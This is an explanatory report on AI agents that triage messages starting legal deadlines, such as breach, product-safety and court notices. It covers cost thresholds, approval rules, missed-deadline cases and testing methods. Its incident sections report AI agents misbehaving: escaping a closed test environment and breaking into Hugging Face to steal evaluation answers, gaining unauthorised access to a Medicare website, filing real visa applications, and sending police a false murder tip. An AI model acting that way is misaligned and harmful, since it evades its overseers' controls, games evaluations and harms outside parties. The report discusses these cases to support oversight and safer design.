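With a weight of 10, the review threshold of 0.075% corresponds to an output of about 0.74%. This assumes that the training worked perfectly, so the company should check the result against real messages. Because the chances are so small, somebody would have to read about 4,000 messages of one kind and find no triggers to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.075% of them are triggers.

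### Recording, alerting and notifying

A company can respond to a doubtful message in ways other than reviewing it. The same calculation gives a different threshold for each action, because the cost of a false alarm differs between them. In this table, L is still $20,000, and all the costs except the $15 review are invented for illustration.

| Action | Cost | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|
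| Record a provisional start | $0.02 | 0.0001% |
| Ask a person during office hours | $15 | 0.075% |
| Telephone a person at night | $200 | 1% |
| Notify a regulator | $2,000 | 10% |

No single threshold for the probability that a deadline has started would suit both recording messages and reporting to regulators. If the threshold were 10%, the agent would keep no record of most doubtful messages. If it were 0.0001%, the agent would send regulators a report about almost everything.

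The bottom row applies only while there is doubt. Once a company knows it must report, it has to do so even if reporting costs more than the likely fine. The agent should record the start time immediately, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it a month later. The privacy officer may make a better decision about whether to notify by waiting until Saturday for the supplier's logs than by deciding at 10:10 on Friday from one vague sentence. But the officer can't wait for perfect evidence, because the GDPR also forbids undue delay within the 72 hours.

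The provisional start should be the earliest time a regulator could reasonably choose. For the supplier's first email, that is 10:05 on Friday, even though the company probably wasn't aware of a breach then. This means the company gives up the time the EDPB allows for investigation.

The agent should record two provisional dates for the burned table. If the four complaints are already reportable, the company has 24 hours to report them, ending on Monday because the weekend doesn't count. If they aren't clearly reportable, it has until 18 December to investigate. The agent should ask the product safety manager to decide by Monday which date applies.

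A regulator may ask to see the record, so its wording matters too. The agent can accurately write "earliest arguable start: 10:05", but "became aware: 10:05" would concede a legal point that nobody has decided. Tavares also asked the EDPB whether a company needs evidence of when it became aware, or whether a line in the incident report is enough. An entry the agent made within minutes, with the supplier's exact words and each possible start time, would be better evidence than a line somebody wrote afterwards.

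### The case for fewer alerts and notices

The formula does not account for reviewer fatigue. In the sample inbox, a person would spend 15 minutes on each of 1,240 messages, 1,144 of them harmless. Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them, and a privacy officer could easily do the same.

If the company reviewed only the plain reports and the mentions of heat, it would read 240 messages containing 76 triggers, instead of 1,240 messages containing 96. The lower threshold would therefore catch fewer triggers if the extra reading made an otherwise perfect reviewer miss more than about a fifth of them. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for messages that start legal deadlines, so a company would have to measure it on its own reviewers. The company can also reduce the reading, for example by sending the manager all the heat complaints about one charger model as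 a single item.

**Needless notices also burden regulators and the public.** Officials who receive a thousand reports of "unusual access" may read none of them carefully. The European Commission's proposal to require reports only of high-risk breaches would cut the number of these notices. Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting is burdensome. They suggest periodic reports for less urgent AI incidents, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Customers who receive too many warnings stop reading them, which is one reason the GDPR sets a higher threshold for telling the people affected than for telling the authority.

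An early notice may also concede facts. If a company writes "we have suffered a breach", that sentence may be used against it in a lawsuit, and some liability insurance policies forbid the company to admit fault without the insurer's consent. The consumer product rule reduces this risk by letting a firm deny in its report that there is a defect. The Commission also doesn't routinely publish reports before its staff make a preliminary finding of a hazard. But a firm that wants confidentiality must ask for it in writing, and after that finding the Commission will no longer keep the names of the firm and the product confidential.

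These objections are strongest against warning customers, because a company can't undo the alarm caused by an email to 50,000 people. They are weakest against recording a provisional start, which alarms no one. Notifying a regulator falls in between. If the doubt is serious and the law lets a company correct its notice, as the GDPR and the consumer product rule do, a careful early notice is usually safer than silence.

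### A real breach dismissed and a false tip sent

In August 2023, someone using the name Anna wrote to the genetic testing company 23andMe through its customer contact page. She claimed to have data on more than 10 million customers and threatened to "destroy" the company if it wasn't honest with her. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the company's response, in which people, not an AI agent, made all the decisions.

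23andMe's incident response team opened a ticket on 14 August and gave it the lowest priority, the level for a lost laptop or ID badge, although the company's procedure gave lost customer data the highest. The team found that an image posted on Reddit as proof matched genuine 23andMe pages. But the image showed the profiles of the chief executive and her former husband, who had shared them publicly, so the team didn't regard it as evidence of a break-in. It checked those two accounts for unauthorised access, found none, and closed the ticket on 18 August as an apparent hoax.

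Anna had exaggerated, but the breach was real, and the company already had other evidence of it. On 6 July, more than a million logins, mostly to one account, had taken the site down, and at the end of July somebody had tried to transfer the profiles of about 400 customers to other accounts. Nobody had recorded either event in the ticket. A post on a criminal marketplace had offered the same data in very similar words on 11 August, but the company didn't connect it with Anna's messages until October. A team member had pointed out that thieves would probably sell the data on an invitation-only site the team couldn't access, but the ticket shows no follow-up.

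23andMe began a full investigation only in October, after an employee saw customer data for sale on Reddit. The ICO found that raw genetic data was downloaded 84 times from compromised accounts after the team had closed the ticket. It fined the company £2.31 million for security failings, including its response to these messages, but not for late notification. It did not find that the 72 hours had started in August.

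The team mistook doubt about the size of the theft for doubt about whether a theft had happened. An agent that followed the recognition procedure would mark "signs of an intrusion" as met and the number of customers as missing, then search the company's files for related events. Even if 99 out of 100 such boasts are hoaxes, the 1% chance that this one is real is about 13 times the review threshold of 0.075%. A theft of genetic data could also cost far more than $20,000.

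The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite error on 18 July 2026, when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the killer.

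Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

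Claude wasn't trying to meet a reporting duty or responding to an incoming message, so the case doesn't show how often an agent that reads mail would send needless notices. It does show that a company shouldn't rely on a list of forbidden actions to prevent such notices, because Anthropic's list covered five kinds of harm but not the one that occurred. It is safer to have ordinary software block every outgoing notice that a named person hasn't approved.

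A company that lets its agent practise filling in breach reports should also make sure that the agent can't reach the real authority's website. In another incident, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after their practice websites failed to load, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026).

### An AI incident that experts couldn't classify

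People who know the law well sometimes disagree about whether an event has met the legal test for starting a deadline, even when they know most of the facts. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a closed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the evaluation's answers.

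Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, examined whether California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report this. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three don't fit because they require actual harm, such as bodily injury. They found arguments on both sides about whether each element of the fourth kind was met.

| Element | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
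| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got around their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available route; public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide it |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI had designed the test for hacking in a closed environment, not for an attack on a real company | It happened during an evaluation of hacking ability |
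| It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents that can hack without help could do more damage | The same is true of most improvements in AI; nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

They answer that the law "arguably" did not require a report, so a regulator could disagree. Fischer and Presta likewise found no escape that had clearly met the definition. More evidence could settle some points, such as whether the agents had hidden what they were doing, but not how much extra risk is "material", because that depends on what the legislature meant. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer may need a full investigation to know whether it must report, even though the report is meant to bring such information to light.

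Tests with several arguable elements can mislead an agent. Suppose a law requires three elements, and a lawyer thinks each is 60% likely to be met, independently of the others. The chance that all three are met is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. An agent that marked each element "met" because it was more likely than not would conclude that the law applied, when it probably didn't. If the agent marked them "missing" instead, it would ask for facts that couldn't settle the question. The agent needs a separate mark, "disputed", for elements that should go to a lawyer with the arguments on both sides.

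A 22% chance is still well above the illustrative 10% threshold for notifying a regulator. SB 53 requires little more than the date and a short summary, so a developer could reasonably report what happened without accepting that the law required it. Cross reports that in October the White House's AI task force took a simpler approach, telling AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly fit that description.

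### What the agent may do alone

The agent can act alone if a mistake would have minor consequences and be easy to reverse. A person should take any step that makes a statement to outsiders on the company's behalf, gives up time or ends a duty.

| Matter | The agent alone | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Saves the message, searches company files, asks the sender for missing details | Decides whether conflicting evidence is enough |
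| Legal test | Compares the facts with the register and marks elements as disputed | Decides disputed elements |
| Start time | Records the earliest arguable time and any later ones | Replaces it with a later time |
| Notice | Drafts it from established facts | Approves and sends it |
| Warning to customers | Tells one customer to stop using a product that has burned something | Approves any general warning |
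| End of the duty | Proposes closing the record and gives the reason | Closes it |

For the supplier's first email, the procedure might run as follows.

1. At 10:05 on Friday, the agent saves the email, records the provisional start and calculates the due date of 11:00 on Monday.
2. By 10:10, it has asked the privacy officer to take on the matter and the supplier to say by 15:00 whether anyone outside the company opened or copied the customer table.
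3. At 15:00, if the supplier hasn't answered, the agent asks the privacy officer to telephone the supplier. Silence is not evidence that the data are safe.
4. By Saturday noon, the agent has drafted a short notice that separates what the company knows from what it is still checking.
5. By 09:00 on Monday at the latest, the privacy officer either sends the notice or records why the company isn't yet aware of a breach. If the supplier confirms the breach earlier, the officer sends the notice without waiting for Monday.

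If nobody has decided by 09:00 on Monday, the scheduler telephones the deputy and then the head of legal. If neither answers, the agent still should not send the notice itself. The company can correct a GDPR notice later, but the agent might have misread the email or acted on a forged one, and the company would then have made a false report to its regulator without anyone knowing.

A company that wants such a fallback should have its privacy officer approve a fixed text in advance, with blanks only for the date, the supplier's name and the database. Ordinary software could then send it, but only if the warning came from a verified supplier and no one on the list had answered. The company couldn't do the same with written reports to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The chief executive should sign those or delegate the task to a named person in a document filed with the Commission.

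## What missed and late deadlines show

An organisation can miss a deadline because of a failure at any of five stages. *Arrival* fails when the message doesn't reach a person or software that would read it. *Recognition* fails when somebody opens the message but doesn't realise that it starts a deadline. *Dating* fails when somebody calculates the deadline from the wrong event or miscounts the time. *Handover* fails when the person who noticed the deadline doesn't pass the matter to the person responsible, and *action* fails when the responsible person has it but acts late.

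Each of the five stages has recorded cases, but no AI agent read the message in any of them. Most involve people, three involve ordinary software, and in several the organisation was slow but missed no legal deadline.

| Case | Stage that failed | What handled the message | Legal deadline missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald Coast Utilities: a court order sent by email | Arrival | An email filter | Yes, 30 days to appeal |
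| Tesla: crash reports | Arrival, if Tesla's explanation is right | Data collection software | Apparently, for many reports; the regulator opened an audit |
| Services Australia: a warning from OpenAI | Arrival, then handover | People | None identified; slow |
| 23andMe: a hacker's messages | Recognition | People | No finding of one |
| Ms Raison's employment claim | Dating | People | Yes, by three days |
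| Twitter: a bug report | Handover | People | Yes, 72 hours |
| Booking.com: a hotel's emails | Handover | People | Yes, 72 hours |
| Capita: a security alert | Action | Software raised the alert; people responded late | No, the company's own one-hour target |
| OpenAI: telling Services Australia | Action | People | None identified; slow |

Some of these cases could go in a different row. For example, Booking.com's account manager may not have recognised the hotel's emails as a sign of a breach, in which case the first failure was in recognition rather than handover.

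### Services Australia's inbox

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics website, though apparently not to anyone's personal records. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the site, learned of this from an email. On 23 November, at a senator's request, the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on these documents, in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

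| From | To | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI hadn't noticed the access, or hadn't yet recorded it |
| 12 August | 10 September, 2.42am | 29 days | OpenAI knew but hadn't told the agency |
| 10 September, 2.42am | 11 September, 2.12pm | 35½ hours | The email was unread |
| 11 September | 15 September | 4 days | Security staff checked whether the weakness was real |
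| 15 September | About 19 September | 4 days | The news had not yet reached the Prime Minister's office |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am on a Thursday in Canberra (9.42am Wednesday in San Francisco), to an address that Services Australia publishes for reports of security weaknesses. Staff found it on Friday afternoon in a "daily sweep" of the inbox. A sweep at the same hour every day would have found it within 24 hours, so Thursday's sweep must have happened before 2.42am, missed the email or not taken place.

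The agency had never promised to read that inbox quickly. On its page *Report a cyber security system risk*, last updated two weeks before the incident, Services Australia offers to confirm receipt within five business days and to reply within 21 if it confirms the risk. Those times are reasonable for a hobbyist reporting a flaw in a web form. The page also tells people to report cyber-attacks to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, instead of using that address.

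OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability", which suited the inbox, but it also reported that one of OpenAI's models had already exploited it. The security team handled the email as a vulnerability report. It began triage on Friday and on Monday started testing whether the vulnerability was real. That evening it passed the work to analysts in the agency's operations centre, and it had confirmation on Tuesday. The centre runs around the clock, but the email took four days to reach it.

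The team had some reason to check the email first, because public inboxes of this kind attract mistaken and invented reports, and anyone can claim to be writing from OpenAI. But the email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and the team could have telephoned OpenAI while it was testing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, says that the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the offer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing that day.

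News also spread slowly within the government. The agency's chief information security officer gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" on the Monday, and the agency told the Signals Directorate on the Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. By then, some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

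No legal deadline appears to have expired. Australian privacy law gives an agency up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach of personal information, and there is no sign that the OpenAI agent obtained any such information. If a stricter rule had set a deadline 72 hours after the email was received, that deadline would have passed at 2.42am on Sunday, before anyone had begun testing.

An AI agent could have read the email within a minute of its arrival, which would have saved at most 35½ hours, or about a sixth of the nine days. People spent the rest of the time verifying the report and passing it on. The agent would have helped with that only if it had also asked OpenAI for the briefing and kept asking for a named person to take charge.

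### OpenAI's own delay

OpenAI held the information for far longer than Services Australia did. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and found the Australian activity in mid-August. The review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age.

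The company says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to be thorough is understandable, since an early message that wrongly raised the possibility of stolen medical records could have alarmed millions of people. But the email OpenAI eventually sent was five paragraphs long and left the evidence for a later briefing. Most of it could presumably have gone out in August, with a sentence saying that the company was still checking whether the agent had reached any patient records.

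OpenAI also told the affected organisations at different times. It told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day the Prime Minister made the breach public. OpenAI explained the last date by saying that the activity on the institute's website fell below the company's disclosure thresholds. Bot Mutiny points out that the company hasn't said what those thresholds are. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether it applied them correctly.

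OpenAI could have told the government more directly when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, earlier in September. Marles has said that Altman didn't mention the incident. Altman may not have known about it, which would mean OpenAI had a handover problem of its own, because its security team had recorded the incident weeks before.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the channel as well as the delay, calling the manner of the notification "unacceptable" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

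At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and sends regular updates. Kwon also said the company would support mandatory reporting of such breaches, which is consistent with no law having set it a deadline.

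Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". The next day, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip that its model had sent in July, although part of the delay came before the company had found the tip. The time allowed in promises of prompt notice usually starts at discovery, so an organisation that is slow to discover what its agents have done can keep such a promise and still notify the people affected months after the event.

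### Failures in ordinary software

In three other cases, software handled the message or the data before any person did. None of this software was a language model, but a company that puts an agent in charge of its mail will still rely on all these kinds of software.

**An email filter deleted a court order.** In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe* (Florida First District Court of Appeal, 2017), a trial court had emailed an order to the lawyers for a public utility, which then had 30 days to appeal. The lawyers said they learned of the order only after the deadline, and asked the court to reopen the matter.

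The court's records showed that the law firm's server had accepted the email. The firm had set its spam filter to delete suspected spam permanently, without telling the recipient. A former technology consultant to the firm testified that he had warned against this setting and that the firm hadn't wanted to pay for a safer one. The appeal court upheld the refusal to reopen the matter, reasoning that a law firm that knowingly used a defective system to save money could not claim excusable neglect.

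Reading quarantined mail, as the recognition procedure requires, would not have helped here, because the filter left nothing to read. An agent would have had to check a source outside the inbox. A lawyer on the other side testified that his firm had a paralegal check the court's website for new orders every three weeks. With a 30-day limit, that check leaves at least nine days to appeal even if every email from the court disappears. A company can do the same for other messages that are also posted outside the inbox, such as notices on a supplier's portal or complaints in a regulator's public database, but not for a customer's email about a burned table, which has no other copy it can check.

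The decision is about a narrow rule for reopening judgments, so it doesn't settle how courts would treat an agent's mistakes. But the judges looked at who had chosen the settings and what warnings those people had received, and a court could easily ask the same questions about an agent's settings. A company that turned off the register check to save on computing costs would be in much the same position as the law firm.

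The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance or self-driving systems. In August 2025, it opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. The order in force at the time required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them.

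Tesla told the regulator that the delay came from a problem with its data collection, which it had since fixed. Many of the overdue reports had arrived in a single batch, and others on a rolling basis. That pattern fits Tesla's explanation, because a fault in a data feed can delay every report that depends on it until somebody notices, unlike an employee overlooking a single crash. The audit was to examine the cause and extent of the delays and whether any reports were still missing, so opening it did not mean the regulator had found that Tesla broke the rules.

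Whether Tesla missed the deadlines depends partly on what counts as notice. NHTSA's order defines notice as information that a company has received from any source and in any form, including reports from vehicles, whether or not it has been verified. Data that reached Tesla's servers and went no further would probably count, but if the data never left the car, it probably wouldn't, and the late reports might have been legally on time. The definition doesn't mention employees, so it avoids the gap that an AI agent creates under the medical device rules, and a regulator could copy it to close that gap.

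**Capita's staff responded too late to a prompt security alert.** Capita is a British outsourcing company whose services include administering pensions. In March 2023, an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. According to the ICO, which fined the company £14 million in October 2025, Capita's security software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. Capita's target was to respond to such alerts within an hour, but it took 58 hours to isolate the computer. In that time the attackers moved further into the network, and they went on to steal the personal data of 6.6 million people.

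The ICO found that Capita's security team was understaffed and had been missing its response targets for at least six months before the attack, so better detection would mainly have lengthened the queue of alerts. The ICO fined Capita for poor security, not late notification, so this belongs among the cases of slow action. But if a regulator had counted the GDPR's 72-hour notification period from the alert, Capita would have had only 14 hours left when it isolated the computer.

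Like Capita's software, an agent can correctly mark the supplier's message about "unusual access" as high priority within minutes, but nothing will happen if the privacy officer already has 200 such messages. A company can identify this problem in advance, as Capita could have, by checking how often its staff meet their existing targets.

### How common late reports are

Individual cases don't show how often organisations are late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) provides a good measurement for medical devices. It covers 4,432,548 initial reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022, and compares the date the manufacturer learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. Manufacturers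 ordinarily have 30 days to report.

| Time from notice to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Excluding undated reports, 16% were late. Two thirds of those were more than six months old, too late to be explained by a miscounted holiday or a slow week. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, and 13 devices for about half. This concentration suggests problems at a few companies rather than thousands of employees each forgetting a form. Those companies may have had a backlog, a faulty process, or old complaints that somebody later reclassified, but the dates alone can't show which.

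The study covers people and conventional software, since hardly any manufacturer could have used a language-model agent for complaints before 2023. It therefore provides a rough baseline for judging agents. A device maker that judged its agent against a perfect record would be using a standard the industry did not meet, but a company that already reports on time would gain nothing from an agent that was only better than average.

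Regulators can measure lateness automatically. The European Medicines Agency produces automated reports on late submissions of adverse drug reactions. Companies file these submissions electronically, with the date they received the information in a fixed field, so software can compare that date with the submission date without reading the case.

Both methods depend on the date the company enters. If a drug company enters the day its contractor forwarded a report instead of the day the contractor received it, a late report can appear to be on time. A reaction that nobody recognised doesn't appear in the data at all. Unless manufacturers recognise every reportable complaint, the true share of missed deadlines for devices must be higher than the late reports suggest. IQVIA's 459 unreported events from one drug company's support programme make it hard to believe that any large firm recognises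 them all.

### Why no cases involving agents have come to light

No court decision, regulator's ruling or news report appears to describe a language-model agent that read a message, failed to act on it and so missed a legal deadline. Agents may seldom make this mistake, or few companies may yet let them close tickets without a person checking. But even if agents made this mistake every day, there would be little public evidence of it.

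A missed trigger is harder to notice than a system crash, because it leaves a ticket marked "resolved" that looks like the thousands the agent handled correctly. The company would have to reread closed tickets to find it, and has little incentive to do so, since finding a trigger months later may oblige it to file a late report and explain the delay.

Whether anyone else notices a missed deadline depends on who is waiting for an answer, and that varies a good deal across the five messages the charger company received.

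| Message | Who would notice a missed deadline |
|---|---|
| "what do you have on me?" | The former customer, who can complain to the regulator after a month |
| Court order | The other side, which can ask the court to enforce it |
| Price notice | Perhaps the accounts department, when the next invoice is higher; it may not know that the company could have objected |
| Supplier's "unusual access" | Probably nobody, unless the data turns up for sale or the supplier mentions its email to a regulator |
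| Burned table | Nobody, until a worse accident leads somebody to search the old complaints |

The first public cases will therefore probably involve access requests and court orders, where someone is tracking the deadline. A lack of public cases about safety complaints would not show that agents handle them better.

The errors by language models that have become public fit this pattern. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers had looked for the cases and couldn't find them. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's mistake about a time limit. The chatbot had told a passenger that they could apply for a bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying the ticket, but the airline didn't accept applications after travel. The passenger had kept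 a screenshot. Air Canada did not explain what kind of software the chatbot was. In both cases, the error was in something the software had written and was read by a person with a reason to check it, whereas an agent that overlooks an incoming message writes nothing to check.

Even when a late report is public, the record may not show what caused the delay. The dates in the BMJ study don't show who or what first read each complaint. Under the GDPR, a company that reports late must give reasons, but it could truthfully describe an AI agent's mistake as "an administrative error in our customer service team". Tesla's explanation to NHTSA, a problem with data collection, could likewise describe a fault in many kinds of software.

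Regulators are also slow. The Irish and Dutch regulators each took about 23 months after the missed deadline to decide the Twitter and Booking.com cases. Capita was fined 31 months after the attack. At that pace, if a company's agent caused it to miss a breach report in the summer of 2026, the public wouldn't find out until 2028 or 2029.

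## Testing whether an agent catches these messages

Missed triggers seldom come to light by themselves, so a company has to test its agent to find out whether it catches them. The tests are hard to design because messages that start deadlines are rare.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose the charger company receives 10,000 messages a month and only ten of them start a deadline, a tenth as many as in the earlier sample inbox. Its agent has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 2% of routine messages. In an average month, this happens:

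| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True triggers | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Routine messages | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

The agent's precision is 9.5 / 209.3, or about 4.5%, so a reviewer finds one real trigger in every 22 flagged messages. Its *accuracy*, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is 98%. An agent that never flagged anything would be wrong only about the ten real triggers, so its accuracy would be 99.9%, and a company choosing between the two by accuracy would pick it.

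Niklas Norén, head of research at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization on drug safety, makes the same point about duplicate reports in Drug Safety Matters' *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*. A program that labelled every pair of reports "not a duplicate" would be extremely accurate but would find no duplicates. According to CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), if 10% of a million reports have one duplicate each, only one random pair in 10 million is a duplicate.

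Low precision can be acceptable when a review costs much less than a missed deadline. At the earlier figure of $15 a review, the 209 reviews cost about $3,140, or $330 for each trigger caught, compared with an assumed $20,000 for a missed deadline.

A vendor might instead advertise the low share of its agent's dismissed messages that were triggers. That share is only 0.1% for the agent that never flags anything, so the figure is almost meaningless. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) measured how far this kind of figure can differ from the share of real events that a system misses. They used 5,037 expert-labelled alarms from heart monitors in intensive care, and limited the share of silenced alarms that could be genuine. With a 5% limit, the system silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms (2.4%) over repeated runs, and with a 10% limit it silenced 690 (16%).

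### How hard misses are to rule out

If an agent misses a share m of all triggers, the chance that it catches every one of n test triggers is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

| Test triggers, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

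Only ten triggers arrive in a month, so an agent that misses a quarter of them on average could still catch all ten. To find 300 triggers by random sampling, people would have to read about 300,000 messages, or two and a half years of mail. Even at a minute each, that would take 5,000 hours.

Checking the messages that the agent didn't flag is no easier. Suppose people read 3,000 of the month's 9,790 unflagged messages and find no triggers. The upper bound on the share of triggers is 0.1%, which allows about ten among the 9,790, as many as the company expects in the whole month. (A more exact calculation, which allows for the sample being almost a third of the pile, gives eight.)

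Medical imaging has the same difficulty. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), some rare findings appeared in only 3 to 21 examinations, too few to tell a model's performance from chance. A model that caught all 21 could still have a true miss rate of 13%.

These bounds assume that the test triggers are independent. Twelve complaints about one faulty batch of chargers are closer to one test than to twelve, because an agent that recognizes one will probably recognize the rest. Syed and Yasaei had a similar problem because their recordings averaged more than two alarms each, so they checked separately whether this affected their results.

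**Trying many versions also weakens the evidence.** If a company tests 20 versions of the agent's instructions, one may catch everything by luck. A simple correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by 20. To show a miss rate below 1%, the winning version must catch 597 triggers without a miss, compared with 299 if only one version is tested. Syed and Yasaei compared 885 candidate settings and could confirm on separate data that the chosen setting met the 5% limit in only 1 of 15 runs. When they used other data to decide beforehand which settings to compare, they could confirm this in 8 runs.

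### Advice from drug safety

Drug safety specialists have long worked on rare events, and their advice applies almost unchanged to an inbox. Norén, Meldau and Ellenius draw on three systems in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (2025): rules that find reports about pregnancy, software that detects duplicates, and a language model that removes people's names. They warn that a test set can make a system look better than it is if the share of positive cases is unrealistic or difficult cases are missing. They also recommend reviewing individual cases in a structured way and setting performance targets that reflect the harm each kind of error does.

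The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) published its report through a working group of regulators, companies and academics. Norén helped lead part of the work, so the two documents aren't independent. The report recommends that developers settle every design decision before they see the test set. It also says the people who label the test cases should preferably not know which model the company is testing.

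CIOMS also wants individual errors examined. If software that removes names leaves in a full name after "Mr", users will lose trust in it, however good its overall recall. If it leaves in "AF", which could be someone's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation, even an expert might not know whether it made a mistake. Successes need the same attention, because a system may be getting only the easy cases right.

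After launch, the amount of human checking should depend on how much harm an undetected error could do. A company that leaves people out of an important process should justify this with a risk assessment. When the system changes, the company should focus its checks on what changed, and can rerun examples with known correct answers.

People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, so an agent's human checkers may become less reliable as the agent improves. If a person and an agent work together, CIOMS recommends testing them together and allowing for differences in skill between people.

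Norén says in the interview that the working group deliberately avoided detailed specifications, so a company has to choose its own pass marks. He expects many buyers to be disappointed when results on adjusted test sets don't carry over to real use. He advises them to run a pilot on their own data.

### Enriched test sets and matched pairs

An *enriched test set* has a much higher proportion of triggers than the real inbox, so testers can measure recall without reading 300,000 messages. But it greatly overstates precision. On a set of 300 triggers and 300 routine messages, the charger company's agent would catch 285 triggers and raise six false alarms, giving a precision of 98%, compared with 4.5% in the inbox.

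The company can correct for this if it knows the agent's recall r, its false-alarm rate f and the true share of triggers π:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The correction works only if the routine messages in the test set resemble those in the inbox. The estimate of f will be too high if the set is full of deliberately confusing messages, and too low if it is full of newsletters. It is safer to run the agent on a random sample of real mail and have people check everything it flags. CIOMS points out that such a sample doesn't measure recall, and that the company has to repeat the test, or at least check more messages, whenever it changes the model.

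Enrichment can also inflate recall. If staff find test triggers by searching for "fire" and "breach", they collect the messages that are easiest to recognise. The set needs triggers that the company discovered in other ways, such as an early complaint noticed only after a product recall.

A **matched pair** is two messages that differ in a single legal element. It tests whether the agent relies on the law or on tone and vocabulary. The company should give credit only when the agent gets both messages right. An agent that flags every alarming message would get half of the messages right, but none of the pairs. Both messages and any near copies must stay out of training, or the test will partly measure memory. A good score shows that the agent can make the distinctions somebody thought to write down. It doesn't estimate recall on real messages, which don't arrive in pairs and may be confusing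 in ways nobody anticipated.

### Planted messages and a second detector

A company can send fake deadline-starting messages to its own live inbox, much as airport security projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. This tests every stage from arrival to action, including the spam filter and whether the privacy officer will accept a handover on a Friday afternoon. Loading a test set directly into the agent skips most of these stages.

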